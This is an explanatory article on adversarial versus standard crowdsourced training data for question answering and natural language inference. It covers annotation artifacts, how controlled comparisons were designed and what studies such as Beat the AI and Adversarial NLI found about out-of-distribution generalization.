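# Adversarial versus standard crowdsourced training data: what controlled comparisons show about out-of-distribution generalization

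## What is adversarially written training data, and why was it expected to generalize better?

Supervised language models learn a task from labelled examples. Most large sets of these examples come from crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In standard collection, workers write examples with no model involved. In adversarial collection, they try to write examples that a trained model gets wrong. The model answers each example as they work, and they earn more when it is wrong. Researchers call this model the *model in the loop*.

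Examples written to defeat a model are almost by definition a hard test for that model. It is much less obvious whether they also make better training data, and experiments, mostly from 2019 to 2022, tried to measure this. The experiments mostly used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google released in 2018 and Facebook in 2019, both pretrained on a large body of general text. The experimenters *fine-tuned* these models, which means they continued the training on thousands of examples of one task, and checked whether adversarial or standard examples produced the better model.

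### The two tasks and their scores

Most of the comparisons use extractive question answering or natural language inference (NLI). In extractive question answering, the model must answer a question by selecting a span of words from a passage. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) includes a typical item from standard data collection, in which the passage introduces a Pink Floyd album, the question asks which company released "The Dark Side of the Moon", and the answer is "Harvest Records".

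In NLI, the model gets a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large corpus from standard collection whose premises are photo captions. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails the hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family" is neutral because it may or may not be true. The hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of her sticks contradicts the premise.

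The score for NLI is plain accuracy. Question answering has two scores, both from 0 to 100. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for word overlap. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R), multiplied by 100. If the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1, F1 is 80 and EM is 0. Humans score 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1 on SQuAD, the best-known question answering dataset, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020).

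A test set held out from the training collection shares that collection's quirks. An *out-of-distribution* test set differs from the training data in its source or in how people wrote it. For example, biomedical or trivia questions are out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on questions about the openings of Wikipedia articles. Here, "generalizing better" means scoring higher on out-of-distribution test sets.

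### Annotation artifacts

SNLI's workers received a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Workers who do this quickly, for pay, tend to fall into habits that leave patterns in the data. In the bamboo example, the entailed hypothesis drops the people's gender and gives an imprecise number, the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction contains "not". A pattern that lets a model predict the label without doing the task is called an *annotation artifact*.

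The usual way to detect artifacts in NLI is the hypothesis-only test. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, the classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from many genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

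To find which words helped predict the class, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log [p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class))], which is high when a word appears with a class more often than it would if the two were independent. Negations such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, probably in part because SNLI's instructions to workers included an example that used both words in the entailed hypothesis for a premise about dogs running through a field. Hypothesis length also helped predict the class. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

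The existence of a cue does not prove that a full NLI model uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"), then re-tested three models that were strong at the time. The best of them scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This is good but imperfect evidence that the models use such cues, because some examples are easy for legitimate reasons. For example, a model that has learned that a dog is an animal has learned something about inference.

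It is hard to repair a finished dataset by removing the easy examples, because this can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues suggested intervening during annotation instead, for example with baseline or adversarial systems that flag examples relying on overused patterns.

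These artifacts persist. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction cues that a hypothesis-only model picks up. Artifacts also appear when language models replace the crowdworkers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on model-written NLI data, and that a classifier trained on one model's output transfers better to other models' output than to SNLI.

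Question answering also has shortcuts, chiefly word matching. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, labelled 100 SQuAD questions by the kind of comprehension each one needs. For 57% of them, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question, so a model can answer them by finding the sentence most similar to the question.

### How workers write the two kinds of data

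*SQuAD* (2016) is a good example of standard collection. A worker read a paragraph from Wikipedia, typed up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each in the text. Workers were asked to use their own words and could not copy and paste from the paragraph. Other workers then received the questions without the answers and selected the shortest span that answered each one. Of the development and test questions, 2.6% were marked unanswerable by at least one of these other workers.

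Kaushik and colleagues ran standard and adversarial collection side by side, so their procedure shows where the two part. In the adversarial version:

1. The worker reads the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. One such passage is about Blondie's song "One Way or Another" and gives its place on two charts: 24th on the Billboard Hot 100, 7th on the RPM 100 Singles.
2. The worker types a question. One worker asked which chart the song had climbed besides the Billboard Hot 100.
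3. The worker highlights the answer in the passage, here "RPM 100 Singles".
4. The model in the loop (a fine-tuned BERT, or ELECTRA, another pretrained model) answers the same question, and the software computes the F1 between the two spans. Below 40, the model counts as wrong. Suppose it had answered "Billboard Hot 100": one word in three matches in either direction, F1 is 33, and the worker wins.
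5. The worker earns $0.75 for a set of five questions, plus $0.15 for each one that fools the model. Five wins double the pay.
6. Separate workers check about a fifth of the questions, to see whether the passage answers them and whether the marked answer is right. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions fail, the researchers discard everything that writer produced.

Writers in the standard group got the same passages and base pay, and their questions went through the same check, but they had no step 4 and no bonus.

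Bartolo and colleagues set the F1 threshold at 40 so that "New York City" would pass when the marked answer is "New York". But a model still fails if the right answer is a single word and the model returns a five-word span containing it, because F1 is then only 33.

Adversarial protocols differ in what happens after a failed attempt. In *Beat the AI*, writers had to keep trying until the model got a question wrong, and the researchers kept only the questions that fooled it. The interface warned writers that the AI was "quite smart" and told them to avoid reusing words from the paragraph. The *fooling rate*, the share of written examples that the model gets wrong, was 59.4% against BiDAF (an older model without BERT's kind of pretraining), 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues also stored the questions that the model answered correctly, so they could later test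 whether it matters that a question fools the model or only that the writer tried to fool it.

The best-known procedure for NLI comes from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The writer receives a premise and a target label, writes a hypothesis to fit them, and then sees the probability the model gives to each label. If the model predicts the target label, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. In one example, the premise reported the assassination of a Mexican journalist and the target was "entailment". The writer wrote that another individual "laid waste" to him, and the model predicted neutral.

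Human verification matters more here than in standard collection, because the easiest way to make a model "wrong" is to mislabel the example. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.7% of examples. The share was only 18.3% when counting just those where at least two human verifiers agreed with the writer's label. Writers earned the bonus only for these verified examples.

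### The case for writing against a model

Suppose a model has learned from SNLI that "not" signals contradiction. A worker asked to write a contradiction gains nothing by using "not", because the model will classify the example correctly. A worker asked to write an entailment can use "The woman on the dock is not alone", which follows from the bamboo premise, and has a fair chance of fooling the model and earning a bonus. Because the new data pairs "not" with entailment, the word becomes less predictive, and a model trained on this data has to rely on something else, ideally the premise. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. Nie and colleagues make the general claim that if a bias exists, people can exploit it to fool the model, and the resulting examples are useful training data until the bias is gone.

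Another argument is that money is better spent on examples a model gets wrong, because a model that already answers most standard questions learns little from another thousand like them.

Some early evidence fits this explanation. The share of questions whose answers the passage states almost word for word fell from 57% in SQuAD to 8% in the *Beat the AI* questions written against BiDAF, so writers mostly avoided questions that word matching solves. In *Adversarial NLI*, a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 71.8% on SNLI but between 29% and 33% on the three adversarial test sets, which is chance or below. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those test sets contain only examples that fooled a model trained on much the same data, so the old cues were bound to fail on them. In a fairer check, the hypothesis-only model was trained on the adversarial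 data itself and reached 51.0% on the first round's test set and about 42% on the other two. Adversarial writing seems to leave fewer artifacts than standard writing, but it does leave some.

The choice of training data matters to AI-safety researchers because a model can learn a cue that matches the right answer throughout training but not in later use. The training score doesn't show whether the model learned the cue or how to find the right answer. When what it learns is a goal, this problem is usually called goal misgeneralization. The hypothesis-only cues are a small, easily inspected example. One proposed remedy is to search for inputs on which the model fails and train on them. The question-answering and NLI experiments test this remedy on models that take little enough compute to train many times.

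### The worry about odd examples

The bonus depends only on whether the model fails, not on whether the questions are varied or resemble those people ordinarily ask. A worker who has two or three minutes to write five questions and discovers one trick therefore has a strong incentive to use it five times. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, credit Bowman and Dahl with the objection that writers may produce unnatural examples, or concentrate on a narrow set of unusual ones that are hard for models, and that the data could end up less diverse than standard data.

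Some of the published examples are strange. In one, a killer "laid waste" to a man, which few people would write. One question from *Beat the AI* is "What is not in charge?", about a passage that describes some conferences as subordinate to another. A question that fooled BERT in the data of Kaushik and colleagues is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks for two things when the format allows one span. Although the instructions forbade questions about the passage as a text, one worker asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The checkers threw out most questions of that last type, but checking that answers are correct doesn't remove questions that are merely strange.

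The case for adversarial data assumes that the weaknesses a hurried writer can find in a model also cause it to fail on other people's questions. If most of them don't, the model gets better at answering trick questions but may never improve on ordinary test sets. Retraining the model after every round, so that old tricks stop working, is one attempt to make writers find weaknesses that also affect other questions.

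## What has to be held fixed for the comparison to be fair?

Suppose RoBERTa scores higher on some test set after fine-tuning on *Adversarial NLI* than after fine-tuning on SNLI. Adversarial writing may be the reason, but the datasets also differ in other ways. SNLI's premises are photo captions, while *Adversarial NLI*'s are longer passages, mostly from Wikipedia. Different workers wrote the hypotheses, years apart and under different instructions. Any of these differences could change the score. In a fair comparison, the two groups of writers differ only in whether they were trying to fool a model.

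### Writers, passages and pay

Crowdworkers vary in care and skill. If they could choose their task, the most confident might pick the adversarial one for its bonus, and their better writing would look like a benefit of writing against a model. Kaushik and colleagues prevented this by randomly assigning 741 question writers to write against BERT, against ELECTRA or with no model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues instead screened their own adversarial writers by hand and took the standard questions from SQuAD, which other workers had written about four years earlier.

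Randomization keeps the comparison fair only while the groups stay intact. If researchers remove more careless writers from one group than from another, the remaining writers are no longer alike. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara et al., 2021) reports a randomized trial of four ways to collect multiple-choice questions, none of them adversarial. In two of the four, workers had to pass a tutorial and several graded rounds, and only 20% of the 150 who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The trial can measure the effect of the whole protocol, but can't separate the effect of giving writers feedback from that of removing weak ones.

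Wallace and colleagues barred workers from joining more than one group, so nobody could learn tricks for fooling the model and then use them in the standard group. They also ran all groups at the same time of day, since data quality can vary with the hour. They don't report assigning workers at random.

Giving every group the same passages rules out differences in subject matter. A passage full of chart positions tends to lead to arithmetic questions whether or not a model is involved. Kaushik and colleagues used the same 10,000 passages for all three groups, and *Beat the AI* compared its adversarial questions with SQuAD questions about the same passages. In *Models in the Loop*, a later randomized study, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) drew passages for every group from one pool of 10,109. They excluded any passage that shared eight consecutive words with SQuAD, because the model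 in the loop had trained on SQuAD.

Giving both groups the same instructions and base pay rules out the possibility that one tried harder because it had better guidance or wages. Kaushik and colleagues kept instructions and base pay nearly identical, but adversarial writers could double their pay with bonuses, and that alone may have made them work harder. A cleaner design would offer the standard group an equally large bonus for something else, such as writing questions that checkers find clear. Without that bonus, the measured effect of adversarial writing combines the request to fool a model, the live feedback and the extra money.

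### Examples, labels and training runs

More training data usually gives a better model, so the training sets being compared need to be the same size. SQuAD has 87,599 training questions and each *Beat the AI* set has 10,000, so Bartolo and colleagues cut SQuAD down to 10,000. Sets that start out equal can become unequal when checkers reject some of the examples. Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 hypotheses per group, but their checkers rejected adversarial ones more often. That left 7,684 in the standard group, 7,102 from writers who faced a fixed model and 6,911 from writers who faced a model retrained after each round. The standard group had 11% more examples than the last group, so the amount of data can't explain any advantage the adversarial data shows there.

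Both datasets also need the same label checks. Mislabelling is the easiest way to "fool" a model, so an unchecked adversarial set will probably contain more wrong labels, and the harm they do will look like an effect of adversarial writing. Nobody verified the examples in Nie and colleagues' training set that the model got right.

In *Beat the AI*, a question counted as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave the writer's answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, 85% of those against BERT and 83% of those against RoBERTa. Only the validation and test questions went through this check, so the training sets probably contain a similar share of questions that would fail it. A valid question can also fail because it is too hard for the three workers. A strict check therefore removes some of the hard examples that adversarial collection is meant to produce,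 while a loose one leaves in wrong labels. Nangia and colleagues shuffled the questions from all four groups into one checking task, which at least holds every group to the same standard.

A fair comparison needs several training seeds because fine-tuning the same model on the same data with different seeds gives different models. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added parts. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT with new seeds and tested it on validation questions that the original BERT had got wrong every time. The retrained models averaged 19.7 EM, so the questions were difficult partly because they had been selected to fool one particular copy of BERT.

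Kaushik and colleagues trained each model ten times. When they fine-tuned BERT on questions that had fooled it and tested it on standard questions, its exact match (EM) score had a standard deviation of 10.0 points across runs, compared with 0.5 after fine-tuning on standard questions. With a single run per group, a ten-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty in the mean score of the BERT models fine-tuned on the questions that had fooled it to about 3 points (10 / √10).

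Training with several random seeds measures only training noise, not how much the data would have differed with other writers. Wallace and colleagues found that the rate at which workers fooled their fixed model changed from round to round, and they attribute this to differences between workers. A significance test that accounts only for variation between seeds will therefore understate the uncertainty. The direct remedy is to repeat the collection with new workers, which is expensive.

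### Test sets that favour neither group

A test set held out from the adversarial data favours adversarial training, just as SNLI's test set favours training on SNLI. The bias is worse if the test contains only examples that fooled one model, because that model then scores zero by construction. A fair test set comes from people who weren't collecting data for either training set.

Kaushik and colleagues used twelve existing question-answering datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalization. They range from biomedical questions to trivia. But one of them, DROP, isn't neutral, because its question writers worked with the BiDAF model in the loop.

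Wallace and colleagues built a new test set of 1,000 examples with no model in the loop. Three of them wrote 680 examples, and five other researchers wrote the remaining 320. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled each example, and the team dropped 21 for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended label. The test set is independent of both groups in method, but the people who wrote two thirds of it knew the hypothesis under test. It also uses the same ten premises as the training data, so it tests models on new sentences about passages they saw in training.

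In *Adversarial NLI*, some writers contributed only to the test set, so a model can't score well on their examples by learning their writing habits.

### Trying to fool a model versus succeeding

The effect of asking people to write adversarially is easy to confuse with the effect of keeping only the examples that fooled the model. Random assignment isolates the first effect, as long as the researchers keep everything both groups wrote.

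Keeping only the questions that fool the model selects on an outcome. Whether a question fools the model is known only after writers are assigned to groups, and it depends on the writer, the passage and the model. Suppose 100 adversarial writers each write 10 questions. Half are careful and fool the model 20% of the time, and half are careless and fool it 40% of the time, often with ambiguous questions. The fooled-only set then has 100 questions from careful writers and 200 from careless ones. In the standard group, which has the same mix of people, careless writers supply only half of the questions. The comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, but it can't separate the effect of adversarial writing from that of the changed mix of writers.

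Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets to separate the two effects. For each passage, they counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. If three had, then:

- the fooled-only set got those three questions,
- the random adversarial set got three drawn at random from the same five,
- the standard set got three drawn at random from the five that standard writers had written about the passage.

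Random versus standard estimates the effect of asking, and fooled-only versus random estimates the effect of selecting.

This is a good design, but the separation isn't complete. All three sets exclude passages where no question fooled the model, and they take the most questions from passages where many did. For BERT, the training set has 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages, or 3.3 per passage. So in a typical included passage, about two thirds of the adversarial questions had fooled BERT, and a random draw from them would contain about the same share. Among all the adversarial questions written, the share was closer to a quarter. The random set is therefore much more like the fooled-only set than a random sample of all the adversarial questions would be, which probably makes the effect of selection look smaller than it is.

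*Models in the Loop* comes closer to measuring the effect of asking annotators to fool the model, apart from whether they succeed. Bartolo and colleagues kept every valid question, whether or not it fooled the model. Only 1.86% of the adversarial questions did, so nearly all of that training set consists of failed attempts. Of the standard questions, 0.63% fooled the model by accident.

A complete design would also include a fourth set, the standard questions that happen to fool the model. Comparing it with the full standard set would show the effect of selecting such questions when their writers weren't trying to produce them. Kaushik and colleagues didn't build this set.

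### Equal numbers versus equal spending

Ten thousand adversarial examples usually cost more than ten thousand standard ones. Let b be the base pay per written example, r the bonus for each one that fools the model, and f the fooling rate. On average, a written example costs b + r f. If the researchers keep everything, that is also the cost per kept example. If they keep only the examples that fooled the model, the cost per kept example is

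(b + r f) / f = b / f + r.

For example, suppose the base pay b is $0.20 per question, the bonus r for fooling the model is also $0.20, and the fraction f of questions that fool it is 25%. A thousand adversarial questions then cost $200 in base pay and $50 in bonuses, or $0.25 each if all of them are kept. If only the 250 that fooled the model are kept, each costs $1.00, as much as five standard questions. The same $250 would buy 1,250 standard questions.

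Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus $0.15 for each one that fooled the model. The sizes of their datasets imply that roughly 27% of questions fooled BERT and 35% fooled ELECTRA, so each fooling question cost about $0.70 for BERT and $0.58 for ELECTRA, before any checking. The money spent on the 11,330 BERT-fooling training questions would have bought about 53,000 standard ones.

As the model in the loop improves, f falls and the gap between the two costs widens. At the 1.86% rate in *Models in the Loop*, a fooling question costs about 54 base payments plus the bonus, while a question from the keep-everything set costs barely more than a standard one. The median time per question was similar, at 61.5 seconds for an adversarial question and 57.2 for a standard one, but it took 81 minutes of writing to get one valid question that fooled the model.

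The formula assumes that b is the same in both groups, which is fair to workers only if adversarial writing takes no longer. *Beat the AI* paid $2.00 for up to five fooling questions, however many attempts failed, so failed attempts lowered workers' hourly pay. A task took an average of 552 seconds against BiDAF and 722 against BERT, or about $13 and $10 an hour.

Wallace and colleagues put the cost of their adversarial examples at about twice that of standard ones because the adversarial ones took longer to write and verify. *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023) gives the extra time as a reason to add only a small percentage of hand-made adversarial examples to a training set.

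Some costs, such as training writers, are paid only once. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, questions cost $3.76 each in the expert-graded group and $1.75 each in the baseline group, and most of the difference was the cost of training. Each further question from a trained writer also cost $1.75, so the difference in average cost per question shrinks as the dataset grows.

Datasets should be matched on number of examples to find out which kind of example teaches a model more, and on spending to find out which kind is the better use of a budget. The two comparisons can favor different kinds of data, especially when datasets are small, because four extra standard examples may then help a model more than one adversarial one. Once a model has stopped improving on standard data, extra standard examples help little, so the two comparisons should mostly agree.

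### What each study held fixed

The table covers the comparison of adversarial with standard data in each study.

| Study | Writers | Passages | Number of examples | Spending | Label checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues, *Adversarial NLI* | No matched standard group | No | No | No | No |
| Bartolo and colleagues, *Beat the AI* | No: SQuAD's writers were a different workforce | Yes | Yes: 10,000 each | No | No |
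| Kaushik and colleagues | Yes: random assignment | Yes, passage by passage | Yes, passage by passage | No: same base pay, bonus for adversarial writers only | Yes: about a fifth of questions in every group |
| Wallace and colleagues | Partly: separate workers per group, no random assignment reported | Yes: the same ten premises | Partly: equal when written, unequal after checking | No | Yes: at least three checkers per example |
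| Bartolo and colleagues, *Models in the Loop* | Yes: random assignment | Yes: one shared pool | Yes: 2,000 valid examples each | No: same base pay, bonus for adversarial writers only | Yes: three checkers per question |

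## What did the first comparisons find, before writers were assigned at random?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers mostly compared new adversarial data with existing standard datasets written by other people. Models fine-tuned on the adversarial data did much better on adversarial test sets. Their scores on ordinary test sets usually changed little, but fell clearly when the training set held only questions that had fooled a strong model. Other experiments, in NLI, reduced annotation artifacts by changing the writing task without putting a model in the loop, but models trained on the resulting data were no better. None of these studies assigned writers at random, so other differences between the datasets may explain part of each result.

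### Training on questions that fooled BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa

Bartolo and colleagues collected three sets of 10,000 training questions, one each for BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and included only questions that the model answered incorrectly. For the standard set, they took 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. They then fine-tuned all three models on each of the four sets, using ten seeds per combination.

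Bartolo and colleagues took three of their test sets from outside their own adversarial collection. SQuAD's held-out questions favour the models trained on SQuAD. Natural Questions pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages, so it was not designed to favour either SQuAD-trained or adversarially trained models. Many DROP questions require comparing quantities in a passage. Bartolo and colleagues kept only the Natural Questions and DROP questions whose answer is a single span of text, which left 982 test questions from Natural Questions and 1,418 from DROP.

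They also tuned each model on validation questions from the same source as the test. Developers who don't know what questions their model will face can't do this, so the scores are probably a little too high for every training set. The table gives mean F1.

| Training set (10,000 questions) | RoBERTa on SQuAD | RoBERTa on Natural Questions | RoBERTa on DROP | BERT on SQuAD | BERT on Natural Questions | BERT on DROP |
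| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 28.9 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 50.6 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 47.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 71.7 | 62.4 | 47.4 |

RoBERTa's score on SQuAD falls as the model in the loop gets stronger. It drops 2.8 points when RoBERTa trains on the questions that fooled BiDAF and 10.7 when it trains on those that fooled RoBERTa. The standard deviation across seeds is below one point in every case, so training noise doesn't explain the decline. A small loss was likely because the standard set comes from the same source as the test set.

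Bartolo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline. Writers' questions may become less like SQuAD's as the model gets harder to beat, or BERT and RoBERTa may be too weak to learn from data designed to beat them, in which case a better model would gain more. Wrong labels could also contribute, because checkers could answer fewer of the questions written against stronger models.

Results on Natural Questions, the fairest of the three tests, are mixed. RoBERTa scored 4.1 points higher and BERT 1.6 points higher when trained on the questions that fooled BiDAF than when trained on the standard set. When trained on the questions that fooled RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 1.2 points lower than with the standard set, and BERT scored 5.8 points lower.

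RoBERTa's 4.1-point gain is less impressive because its baseline is poor. After training on SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 5.4 points below BERT on Natural Questions, and its score varied a lot across seeds (a standard deviation of 3.1). RoBERTa's best result, 66.9, is still below the 68.2 that BERT reached with standard data alone.

The gains on DROP are much larger, between 12 and 22 points. But DROP's writers also tried to fool BiDAF, so these gains are better evidence of improvement on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. The training questions that fooled BiDAF include more comparisons than the other two sets, which may be why they help most on DROP.

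Results on the three adversarial test sets are similar to those on DROP. On the test questions that fooled RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on SQuAD, 41.0 after training on questions collected the same way, and 39.9 after training on questions that fooled the much weaker BiDAF. A stronger model could therefore still learn from questions written to beat a weaker one, which is useful evidence for anyone who worries that adversarial data will go out of date. BERT also gained far more on its own test set from adversarial training data than from retraining on SQuAD with a new seed.

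BiDAF itself learned little from adversarial data. Its F1 on SQuAD was 54.3 after training on standard data but about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets. Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF lowered its score on other such questions from 15.7 to 11.6. BiDAF lacks the pretraining that BERT and RoBERTa have, so the benefit of adversarial data seems to depend on what a model has already learned.

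### Adding the adversarial questions to all of SQuAD

Bartolo and colleagues also trained on the full set of 87,599 SQuAD questions, with and without 10,000 adversarial ones, because a developer would rarely discard a large standard dataset to train on a small adversarial one.

| RoBERTa's training set | SQuAD | Test questions that fooled BiDAF | Test questions that fooled BERT | Test questions that fooled RoBERTa |
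| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| + questions that fooled BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| + questions that fooled BERT | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| + questions that fooled RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |

The loss on SQuAD disappears when the training set also includes ordinary questions, so the ten-point drop in the earlier comparison came mostly from their absence. The recovery is not very surprising, since nine tenths of the training data matches the test.

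Adding SQuAD also changes the ranking of the three adversarial training sets. When RoBERTa trained on adversarial questions alone, those that fooled BiDAF often worked best. With SQuAD added, those that fooled RoBERTa worked best on all three adversarial test sets, but by small margins. Bartolo and colleagues think that a model trained only on the hardest questions overfits to them, and that a large body of standard questions reduces this.

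Training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together raised RoBERTa's score to 52.7 on the questions that had fooled it, and left its SQuAD score at 86.9. A human checker scored 73.7 on those adversarial questions.

Bartolo and colleagues tested the combined sets on SQuAD and their own adversarial sets, but not on Natural Questions or DROP. They also did not train a model with 10,000 extra standard questions for comparison. The gains of 5 to 19 points on the adversarial test sets are probably too large to come from 11% more data, but the gain on SQuAD, at most 0.4 points, could come from the extra data alone.

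### What the different writers could have changed

The SQuAD questions came from a different workforce, so writer quality may explain some of the gap between the standard and adversarial sets. Bartolo and colleagues screened their writers by hand, kept sampling their work, and discarded everything a writer had produced if fewer than 80% of the sampled tasks passed. SQuAD's writers earned $9 an hour and were advised to spend four minutes on each paragraph. Better-screened writers might produce better training data whether or not a model is in the loop.

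Collecting a new standard set would have been a cheap way to find out. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes a re-run of the SQuAD writing task with new workers, the original directions and interface, and a limit of five paragraphs per worker. The re-run paid $9.60 an hour, the old wage adjusted for inflation. Writing five questions for each of 2,000 paragraphs would take 133 hours and cost about $1,280 in wages at that rate. *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000 in total.

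Without that control, the 4.1-point gain on Natural Questions can't be credited to adversarial writing. The decline from BiDAF to RoBERTa is more trustworthy, because all three adversarial sets used the same screening, pay and interface. The decline could still reflect more bad labels, or a change in which writers stayed as the task got harder.

A model trained on 10,000 questions that fooled BiDAF, and on no SQuAD questions, still scored 80.0 on SQuAD. This result shows what the dataset can teach regardless of who wrote it, so the writers don't need to be matched.

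The 2021 randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues found the same broad pattern on adversarial test sets and often on DROP, but models trained on adversarial data did worse than those trained on standard data on most ordinary test sets.

### Replacing standard NLI examples with adversarial ones

Nie and colleagues first posted *Adversarial NLI* in 2019. They tested whether its 162,865 training examples, written over three rounds, help a model more than the same number of standard examples. The standard examples came from SNLI and MultiNLI, which together have about 943,000 training examples. In the smaller comparison, RoBERTa trained on a sample of these plus either the whole adversarial set or an equal number of further standard examples. In the larger one, it trained either on all 943,000 standard examples or on a set of the same size in which the adversarial examples replaced about 17%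 of them.

The table gives accuracy on the development sets. MultiNLI has two, one with the genres of its training data and one with other genres.

| RoBERTa's training data | Adversarial round 1 | Adversarial round 2 | Adversarial round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres | MultiNLI, other genres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard sample + more standard | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
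| Standard sample + adversarial | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| All standard data | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Same total, adversarial replacing some | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more data-efficient than standard data and that it improves performance even on SNLI and MultiNLI. The gains of 9 to 28 points in the first three columns support these conclusions, but the differences in the last three columns do not. Those are −0.2, +0.5 and −0.1 in the smaller comparison, and +0.1, 0.0 and +0.1 in the larger one. Each of these development sets has about 10,000 examples, so at 90% accuracy the standard error of a single score is about 0.3 points. The paper gives one score per cell and no spread across seeds.

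In these results, replacing the standard examples did not hurt performance on standard tests. But that was easy to achieve, because a model trained on 780,000 standard examples has little left to learn from more of them. Leaving out another 163,000 would barely affect its performance, whatever replaced them.

Nie and colleagues reported that RoBERTa trained with some of the adversarial data reached 91.0% accuracy on MultiNLI's same-genre set, which they called state of the art. The original RoBERTa paper had reported 90.2%, but Nie and colleagues' own RoBERTa reached 90.8% after training on SNLI and MultiNLI alone. Most of the improvement over the published score therefore came from something other than the adversarial data, perhaps adding SNLI or better training settings. For BERT, adding data from the three adversarial rounds to SNLI and MultiNLI lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 90.9% on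 SNLI and from 86.7% to 85.6% on MultiNLI's same-genre set.

They also ran tests that other researchers had built to expose specific weaknesses. These are more informative than SNLI and MultiNLI, because they target the shortcuts that adversarial writing is supposed to remove. Here the comparison is between RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and RoBERTa trained on those plus *Adversarial NLI*:

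- On numerical reasoning, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6%.
- On antonyms, it rose from 81.6% to 85.9% for premises from the training genres, and from 77.2% to 82.1% for premises from other genres.
- On examples with added negations, it went from 61.9% to 62.2% in the training genres and stayed at 61.9% in the others.
- On examples with high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, it fell by about half a point.
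- On the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, it went from 84.5% to 84.7%.

The gains are largest on numbers, which writers often used to fool the model in the first two rounds. Scores barely improve on negation or the hard part of SNLI, the tests that bear most directly on the annotation artifacts Gururangan and colleagues described. If adversarial examples worked mainly by breaking the link between "not" and contradiction, the negation score should have risen.

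### Better pay as a rival explanation

Nie and colleagues remark in their discussion that annotators had better incentives to do a good job in the adversarial setting, and that the data-efficiency result supports this. Their guess is reasonable, since annotators could earn a bonus and pay rose as the rounds got harder.

But if this explanation is right, an equal bonus for standard writers might work just as well, which would weaken the usual case for adversarial data. Nie and colleagues had no standard group of their own, so they couldn't test this. They left a detailed comparison of the two methods' cost and time to future work.

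The source text also differs. Besides Wikipedia passages, the third round used news, fiction and transcripts of speech, which are closer to MultiNLI's range of genres than Wikipedia is. A standard dataset with the same premises might have been equally efficient.

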